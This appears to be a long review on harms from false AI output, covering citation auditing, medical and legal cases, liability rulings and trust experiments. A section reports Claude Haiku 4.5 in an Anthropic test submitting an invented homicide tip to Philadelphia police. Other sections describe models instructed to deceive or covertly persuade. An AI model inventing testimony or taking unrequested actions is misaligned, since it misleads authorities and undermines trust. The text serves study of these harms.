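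Even an accurate checker will produce mostly false alarms when invented references are rare. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports a false-positive rate below 0.5% on 1,212 references from 24 published papers. Suppose a journal receives 100,000 references, of which 0.27% are invented, and its software catches all the invented ones but also flags 0.5% of the genuine ones. It will flag 270 invented references and about 500 genuine ones, so nearly two thirds of the flags will be wrong. The software still reduces the number of references to check from 100,000 to fewer than 800, but a person has to look at each one before accusing an author.

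The software also has to compare more than the title. In the test of 26 models, Topaz and colleagues found that when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the list of authors was correct only 52% of the time. In the other cases, the model typically named the right first author and invented the rest. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* recommends checking that the work exists, that its authors, title and venue match, and that the identifier leads to the right paper, and having a person review anything suspicious. İlter adds that a checker should distinguish a reference it couldn't find from one it couldn't check, because a paper may exist even if the database fails to respond.

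None of these checks shows whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that finds the cited paper and compares it with the claim. Its verdicts agreed with the reference verdicts 71% of the time on real manuscripts, and the median run took 11 minutes. This harder check will matter more as more AI systems search before they write, because search tends to replace invented sources with misreported ones, as the HalluHard results showed.

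## Reported cases of harm from false AI output

Audits and counts of invented references measure how often AI systems make errors, but not what happens to people who act on those errors. Most of the evidence of harm comes from individual cases, including a medical report, some near misses and a growing number of lawsuits. Laboratory tests or computer logs establish the main facts in a few cases, while others rest on a complaint that no court has tested.

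### A man poisoned by a salt substitute

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-documented medical case. A 60-year-old man who had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT. He then went to an emergency department, worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. During his first day in hospital he began to hallucinate and tried to escape. He recovered over three weeks with fluids and an antipsychotic drug.

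The poisoning is beyond doubt. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. The bromide also distorted a routine test, the anion gap, which is the sodium level minus the chloride and bicarbonate levels and is normally positive. His was

141 − (126 + 36) = −21

because the laboratory's sensor counted bromide as chloride.

ChatGPT's part is much less certain. The doctors never saw the man's conversation with it, and they write that nobody will ever know exactly what it contained. Based on the timing, they think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both long out of date. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a statement that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The man may have received a reply about uses such as cleaning. If so,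 it may have contained no false statement, and its fault was leaving out a warning he needed.

He might have harmed himself even without a chatbot. He distilled his own water, ate so restrictively that he was short of several vitamins, and regarded the change as a personal experiment. But he had looked for advice on removing chloride and found only advice on reducing sodium, so the idea of using bromide probably came from ChatGPT. His doctors think a medical expert would have been highly unlikely to mention it. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which state that the service is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

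A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI in California, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The conversations may be available as evidence, but he will also need to show that he would have seen a doctor sooner without them. The BMJ Open audit can't answer such questions because it graded chatbots' replies and did not follow patients.

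### Dangerous recipes and hiking routes

In August 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave had an AI meal planner that turned leftover ingredients into recipes. A user entered water, bleach and ammonia, and the planner produced an "aromatic water mix" that it recommended as a refreshing drink. Bleach and ammonia release a toxic gas when mixed. The user was testing the software and did not intend to drink the mixture, so no one was injured, but the case shows a missing safeguard. In May 2024, Google's AI summaries recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, repeating a falsehood from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit.

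False hiking advice from AI has come closer to causing harm because people have acted on it. In 2025 the BBC reported that a guide in Peru had met two tourists who were about to hike on their own to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. They had already paid about $160 to reach a rural road in the high Andes, and the guide warned them before they started walking. The same report described a couple stranded on a Japanese mountain after ChatGPT gave them the wrong closing time for the cable car.

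That spring, volunteers near Vancouver rescued two hikers who had encountered snow while wearing unsuitable shoes. The hikers had planned their route with ChatGPT and Google Maps, but it isn't established that the chatbot contributed to the incident, since poorly equipped hikers also get stuck in snow without using one.

The most serious injury claim of this kind, which also has the weakest evidence, comes from an anonymous Reddit post in August 2024. It said that a family had gone to hospital after relying on a mushroom guide with AI-generated text and pictures. The post named neither the family nor the book, so readers could not confirm it. None of these recipes and routes is confirmed to have injured anyone.

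### People and companies falsely accused

A false accusation can harm someone who has never used the system that produced it. The table lists five lawsuits from the United States and Germany.

| Case | What the AI output stated | Evidence of harm | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host faced accusations of embezzlement | The one known reader did not believe it | OpenAI won, May 2025 |
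| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A state attorney general was suing the company | Customers allegedly cancelled contracts because of it | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Two people allegedly asked him about such claims | Judge refused to dismiss it, July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | An author was serving life for three murders | Named people allegedly saw the same or similar claims | Amended complaint, October 2026 |
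| Munich publisher v. Google | A publishing house ran subscription scams | Not required for an injunction | Publisher won an injunction, May 2026 |

The clearest alleged link between a false AI answer and a loss is in the case of Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, Wolf River's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after Google searches indicated that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Quinn Emanuel's *Client Alert* adds that, according to the complaint, the pages Google cited did not support the claim, and that Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million. If the customers confirm their accounts in court, their testimony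 would show that a false AI statement changed their decisions. The size of the loss would still depend on how many of them would have cancelled anyway.

James Keene is a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that in May 2025 Google's AI summary said he was serving a life sentence and cited Wikipedia, although the article did not say this. A summary in June 2026 allegedly placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. These details fit Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison to get information for the FBI. The summary probably gave Hall's sentence to Keene. If so, it misreported a source rather than inventing the claim outright.

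Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that he says its AI made about him between August and October 2025. One was that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether Google's systems had produced the statements, because at this stage a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff could conceivably win.

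Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the same AI. He says it generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google pointed out the contradiction in calling the system unreliable and then relying on what it generated. Adams accepted both statements as possible for now. The user count is nearly worthless as evidence of how many people saw the claims, because a chatbot normally has no access to its conversations with other users and can easily invent a precise figure. The two people who allegedly approached Starbuck are better evidence, and Google's logs would be better still.

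### Official decisions based on invented facts

In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The police had given the committee an intelligence report that cited past matches as evidence of risk. One of these, between Maccabi and West Ham, had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first denied that his force had used AI, but in January 2026 he acknowledged that the reference to the match had come from Microsoft's Copilot.

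An invented match was therefore part of the evidence for an official decision, but it probably did not change the outcome. The police inspectorate found several other inaccuracies in the evidence and concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment. Officers who were looking for reasons to support a ban would probably have recommended one anyway.

The consultancy Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on the welfare system. The report cited nonexistent works and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic at the University of Sydney noticed the errors in 2025. Deloitte then refunded part of the fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a GPT model. The government said the recommendations had not changed, so the known harms were the report's reduced reliability and the public money spent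 on it.

In July 2026 an AI system sent an invented statement directly to the police during a test by Anthropic. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model submitted a tip that included the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the killer.

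Claude's false tip entered police records, but the email announcing it went to spam, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police said they had not passed the tip on for investigation. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". They also objected that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", according to the headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

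This case did far less harm than the bromide poisoning, but the logs make it much better documented. It shows that a model with permission to fill in forms can put a falsehood into an official record before anyone has read it. It gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because a model told to perform example tasks on random pages is unusually likely to make up what it types. The spam filter was not a safeguard against invented testimony, since a real witness's tip could have ended up in the same folder.

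### Who is legally responsible

Professionals have generally been held responsible for false output they passed on, including lawyers fined for citing invented court decisions. Companies have tried to deny responsibility for what their public chatbots tell people. The best-known attempt failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline did not allow claims after travel.

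Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. A British Columbia tribunal ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

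*Moffatt* is well known but carries limited weight as a precedent, because a small-claims tribunal decided it and the tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts. The airline also did not explain how its chatbot worked, so the false answer may not have come from generative AI. Still, others have applied the same principle. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent policies.

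In the Munich case, Google had no contract with the publishing house harmed by its AI summary. When someone searched for the publisher's name with the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google's autocomplete offered, the summary began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to unrelated companies and cited a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher. The regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled that the summary was Google's own statement and ordered Google to stop making it, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

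German courts have usually treated a search engine as an intermediary for other people's pages and required it to act only once it learns of an obvious violation. LG München I treated the AI summary differently because Google's system had written its own assessment of the results and added advice on what to do, and some of its claims appeared on none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that people need search results to use the internet but do not need AI summaries, and that if Google were not responsible, the publisher might have nobody to sue, because the other websites had never made the false claims.

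The court also thought Google could check a summary by comparing it with the pages it was based on. Software did this with few errors in the Washington University audit of AI Overviews, so the check is technically realistic. The court did not examine the harder question of whether Google could do it for every search in the moment before the answer appears.

Some of the banned claims, such as that the publisher ignored letters, may have come from anonymous customer reviews. LG München I held Google responsible for those too, because Google had restated them as fact and couldn't show that they were true. So the ruling covers falsehoods repeated from other sources as well as hallucinations. But the court allowed the claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it and the publisher had not shown it to be false.

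Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees a pattern, because courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have also accepted liability for AI output, at least in principle. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court sided with Google over AI summaries that pointed users to cheap imitations of a company's branded perfumes. The Berlin ruling shows that Vetrugno goes too far in concluding that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the Berlin case was about trademarks, and that every statement in the summaries matched a linked search result. The law firm suggests that a provider's risk grows as a summary departs further from its sources.

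The Munich order is also provisional. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that Google planned to appeal, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may consider the wider question through the Hamm case. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* objects that if Google is liable without prior notice, its safest response would be to stop its AI from making any negative statement about a person or company. The AI then could not warn a user who asks whether a suspicious email is a fraud.

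### Why complaints matter more in American cases

A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement without proof of intent or negligence. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", which means that the people responsible knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This is hard to prove when nobody at the company read the text before it appeared.

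Plaintiffs therefore rely on the warnings they sent. Keene says he complained in May 2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error, yet further false statements appeared until September 2026. Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements in his suit. A company that didn't intend a falsehood may be reckless if it knows about it and lets it continue. But a company can't delete an AI answer as it would a web page, because the system generates a new one each time. The Munich publisher's search produced a similar summary after the first complaint, and later a different one with a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

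### Disclaimers in court

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim about him for a journalist. OpenAI won, partly because of its disclaimer. According to the law firm Benesch, the Georgia court held that the output had no defamatory meaning because OpenAI warns users that answers may be inaccurate. Quinn Emanuel notes that the journalist knew ChatGPT might fabricate things. The court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, and Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew this particular answer would probably be false.

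Google has made the same argument in its two cases involving individuals, but so far it has not ended either case. In Keene's case, Google pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes", but the judge considered it a disputed fact whether the notice had appeared. Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers at this stage because she could not tell how they were worded or which users had seen them. She also noted that Delaware, unlike the Georgia court in *Walters*, doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

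Google argued before the Munich regional court LG München I that users know they can't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that a reader had no reason to check a self-contained answer that gave no sign of being unreliable, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The notice TCI Law found at the end of Google's summaries is in small grey type, and it isn't clear whether the summaries in the publisher's case included it. A court might give more weight to a more prominent warning, but readers still couldn't tell from a general warning which sentence is wrong.

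### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm can happen, and sometimes how. The bromide report shows that at least one person acted on such an answer, but it can't show how often people do, because it doesn't count the users who asked a similar question and came to no harm.

A case also rarely shows what would have happened without the AI. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare similar groups of people who did and did not use a chatbot:

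share of harm due to the chatbot = (rate with chatbot − rate without) / rate with chatbot

The bromide report doesn't give the rate of bromide poisoning among chatbot users or among similar people who don't use chatbots. Both rates are needed to estimate what share of users' cases chatbots cause. For example, if the rates were 3 in 10 million for users and 2 in 10 million for non-users (made-up figures), chatbots would account for a third of the cases among users. The rate among non-users isn't zero, because doctors have reported recent cases caused by supplements, sedatives and too much cough medicine.

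It is harder to tell whether a chatbot caused harm when the harm develops gradually. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who developed psychosis for the first time while using a chatbot. They write that it remains unclear to what extent such reports reflect new illness caused by chatbots or existing illness that got worse.

### How incident databases choose cases

Two public databases collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, which its editors review, and accepts alleged harms and near misses as well as proven ones. The OECD's incident monitor instead uses software to find and classify news stories. Either way, a case gets in only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public:

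recorded cases = harms × share noticed × share traced to AI × share made public

If these shares were 10%, 20% and 5%, the databases would contain one in every thousand harms. If publicity about one case then doubled the share made public, the number of entries would double even if no more people were harmed. Lawsuits and strange stories are more likely to be recorded than a bad investment or a delayed visit to a doctor. The databases also exclude cases in which a chatbot prevented harm, for example by sending someone to hospital in time, so they can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

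Entries also differ from the sources behind them. According to the AI Incident Database's title for the bromide case, ChatGPT "reportedly" suggested bromide as a substitute, "leading to" the poisoning. "Reportedly" is suitably cautious, but "leading to" is firmer than the doctors' own account. The OECD monitor's entry on Starbuck's case, OECD's *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), has an AI-written summary, which states as fact that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, accused him of sexual assault. The court has not established that any such statement was made, and the accusations in the suit date from August 2025 onwards, 18 months after Google retired the Bard name.

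## Experiments on whether people believe and act on false AI answers

Experiments, unlike case reports, can show what people would have done without a chatbot, because researchers choose at random who sees an AI system's answer. Researchers can't ethically let anyone follow dangerous advice, so they mostly have people answer quiz questions, win or lose small sums, or rate how strongly they believe a claim.

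### How well people judge an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people in the United States estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and most of the answers came with an explanation.

On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The size of this overestimate probably doesn't carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. Anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would guess too high on such a set. More worryingly, people could hardly tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' own probabilities,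 which users don't normally see, reached about 0.75 to 0.78.

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length and wording of the explanations. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them spot errors. An opening such as "I am not sure" lowered their trust. When the researchers analysed only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But their own answers did not become more accurate, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

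In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions. When an AI system began its answers with "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while adding sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

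### Following an AI that is wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to a chatbot changes how willing people are to say they don't know an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details rarely appear in text online, and the model that participants could consult was nearly always wrong about them.

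The table shows the results of two of the experiments, with 812 and 843 people. In the first, people in the groups with money at stake earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
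| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

In Study 2, people with money at stake lost an average of about 8 cents without the AI and 38 cents with it, if the percentages of correct answers are out of all six questions. When nothing was at stake, access to the AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Having money at stake made people consult the AI slightly less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4. In a later experiment, the advice appeared automatically, like an AI summary above search results, and people declined just as rarely.

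Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was usually wrong. That argument is weak, since the participants had no way of knowing how bad the advice was. Chatbots answer most trivia questions correctly, and newer models got several of these right too, so relying on one may have been reasonable. The experiment still reproduces the situation that makes hallucinations dangerous, in which a system that people have good reason to trust answers questions beyond its knowledge in the same tone as the ones it gets right.

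*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a system that keeps making errors. The researchers had students discuss five questions about physics, probability, logic and facts with GPT-4.5, and told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, which covered a question the student had felt unsure about, it always disagreed with the student.

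In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those with the reliable assistant adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose assistant had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. That 61% is still well above the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance. The model had no detectable advantage when it argued for the correct answer.

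When students didn't see the correct answers, they did not learn to tell the two assistants apart. Across the experiments without feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. Jones and colleagues point out that feedback is often late or missing in real life, for example with historical questions. Someone who asked Gemini about Setsuko's diary would probably never find out that the answer was false.

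These rates overstate the danger of accidental errors in one respect, because the researchers told the model to win the argument and allowed it to lie. An ordinary chatbot may withdraw a false answer when a user objects, or it may elaborate on it, as Gemini and ChatGPT did when Sand asked for their sources.

### Warnings and corrections

AI companies have relied on disclaimers in court, so it matters whether a general warning changes what people believe. The evidence is mixed. In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* found that a warning about AI lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information, but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading article they then read. Correcting the article's claims afterwards did reduce its influence.

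*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a better result for warnings. Reading a short general warning gave participants some protection when they then talked with a model that tried to change their views. One possible reason is that people can argue with a chatbot once they are on guard, whereas an article gives them only its own evidence.

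### False memories

A false answer can also change what people remember of an event they witnessed. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), 200 people watched a video of a robbery. Most of them then answered questions about it, some of them misleading, each using a written survey, a scripted chatbot, or a generative chatbot. The generative chatbot confirmed and reinforced wrong answers, for example by encouraging people to believe that one of the robbers had a tattoo.

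The generative chatbot produced false memories in 36.4% of responses to the misleading questions, compared with 26.8% for the scripted one and 21.6% for the survey. The generative chatbot's rate was nearly three times that of a control group. A week later, its rate was almost unchanged at 36.8%, but the survey's had risen to 29.2%, narrowing the gap between them from about 15 percentage points to 8. Misleading questions produced many of the false memories even without AI.

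In *Synthetic Human Memories*, another 2024 experiment with 200 people, participants looked at photographs and later saw either the same photographs or versions that the researchers had changed with AI. AI-generated videos based on altered photographs had the strongest effect, roughly doubling the number of false recollections.

In both experiments the researchers planted the falsehoods on purpose. But post-training can teach models to agree with users, so an ordinary chatbot could also falsely confirm a detail that a witness only half remembers. The chatbot experiment doesn't show how often that would happen.

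### Whether people open the sources

The best figures on how often people check AI answers come from browsing records. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary about 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of the pages with a summary and 15% of those without one. The searches that produce summaries differ from other searches, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference. Many people also had no need to check because they had asked something simple. But a reader who never opens a summary's links can't tell whether the cited pages support it.

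Laboratory studies rarely measure whether people check AI answers. Several of the earlier experiments compared in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) recorded only whether people accepted a wrong answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment that looked at both acceptance and checking. People who had AI help with medical questions checked facts significantly less than those without it, and did worse. The paper also cites a study in which participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

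How well people catch AI errors depends on what they check the answers against. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked people to judge data that an AI system had extracted from documents. Showing them the relevant passage worked about as well as showing the whole document, and was faster. An explanation written by a language model was also quick to read, but it made people less likely to notice errors.

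*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who used a model's explanations or retrieved passages to judge claims felt confident when they were right, but their average confidence when they were wrong was also above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking a chatbot to explain its answer is therefore a poor substitute for reading the source.

### Trials in which chatbots informed people

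Most of these experiments were designed around wrong answers, but trials that let people use a chatbot normally have had more encouraging results. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people in Britain to research political topics with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine. Before and after the research, participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19.

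Doing research increased the gap between people's agreement with true statements and their agreement with false ones by 0.26 points. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02 points, and people with chatbots finished in roughly 18 minutes instead of 20. In further trials with 1,711 people, GPT-4o had the same effect even when the researchers instructed it to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed.

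This is good evidence that chatbots did not leave people badly misinformed, but the claim that they did exactly as well as search is too strong. The plausible range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13 points. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 points of zero as negligible. They note that their range encloses this band, but equivalence would require the range to fit inside it. Measured against the average gain of 0.26 points, the chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to 50% more effective.

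The web also has a great deal of reliable text on those topics. A chatbot that answers from an official document should do even better. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave one group of California voters a chatbot with access to the official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures, and another group a conventional digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident.

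Chatbots can also correct beliefs that people already hold. In a 2024 study of 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims as true.

Later trials support the result. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a person who started in the middle of the group would end up with a weaker belief than about two thirds of the people who had no such conversation.

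AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model. Some models were told to argue for the theory and others against it, and they could substantially move belief in either direction. A later correction reversed the increase in false belief. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

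These results help separate the effect of a model's errors from the effect of its persuasiveness. A chatbot that argues convincingly from mostly true statements improves people's beliefs, but people have little natural protection if its facts are wrong. Costello and colleagues did find one difference relevant to how misinformation spreads. Debunking conversations made participants' later social media posts much more accurate, while conversations promoting the theories had little effect on their posts.

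### Slow exposure and opinions

Wachter and colleagues fear gradual harm from small errors, but most of these experiments last less than an hour. Velez and colleagues ran a longer one, in which 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used a custom chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned some people to spend eight weeks with a version that covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used the normal chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

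Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, covert argument shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The margin of error for the covert effect on that question runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect could be zero.

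The covert arguments often never reached anyone. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics, 40% of the group never saw a mention of basic income. Assignment to the covert version raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those people is

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

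which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert passages were short, with a median of 54 words about the policy per conversation instead of 212. Some of the effect may also have faded. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, it was about 0.1, although that comparison is not a randomised one.

The experiment is good evidence that occasional hints from a chatbot don't steadily change political views, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of false answers to factual questions. An opinion on basic income depends partly on values, and the chatbot was arguing against a view the person already held. Someone who asks when a treaty was signed usually has no view to defend and wants to accept the answer. They also chose the subject, so the chatbot doesn't have to work its claim into the conversation,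 which was the main obstacle in this experiment.

Accidental errors also don't all shift beliefs in the same direction. A thousand small mistakes about different subjects might give a person many false beliefs without changing their politics. An eight-week study of factual errors would have to test people on the specific things their chatbot told them.

### The argument that the fears are overblown

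*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes the best-known case against the warnings. It considers the concerns that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. On the first, it argues that false content was already plentiful, but most people saw little of it because they didn't look for it and it didn't reach them. Producing more of it cheaply would change neither the demand nor the distribution, on this argument.

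According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, the three researchers noted that polish can conflict with other things content makers want, such as seeming authentic. They argued that personalising a message achieves little if the recipient isn't paying attention, and considered it unproven that AI would make content more persuasive.

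Later evidence undermines the claim about persuasiveness. In experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems changed minds more effectively than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster, which fits the finding that people trust longer explanations more. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI is persuasive but mainly argues that attention is much harder to get.

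Evidence from outside the laboratory has so far supported that argument. Simon and Altay (*Don't Panic (Yet)*, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects of generative AI had not happened. Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) reaches a similar view about persuasion in general. Velez and colleagues also found that persuasive conversations rarely arise on their own, but added that effects as small as those they found could matter in a close election, and that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people use chatbots more.

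However, the argument about demand and distribution mostly concerns people who make false content and need an audience for it. It applies much less well to a false answer to an honest question, because the person asking wants the truth and the product delivers its answer directly to them. A parent who asks Google about a child's bumped head is already paying attention. Wanting to avoid misinformation doesn't help, because the person thinks they are avoiding it.

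Another part of the argument does apply, which is that the effect of a false answer on public knowledge depends on whether it replaces something better. People who don't use chatbots also read errors. The British trials suggest that switching from search to a chatbot makes little difference on average for major political topics, and the chatbots in NPR's test did better than search engines on state falsehoods. Chatbots compare less well with search where reliable text is scarce. A student who had searched the web for Setsuko's diary would have found no copy of it, whereas Gemini supplied an account of what it said.
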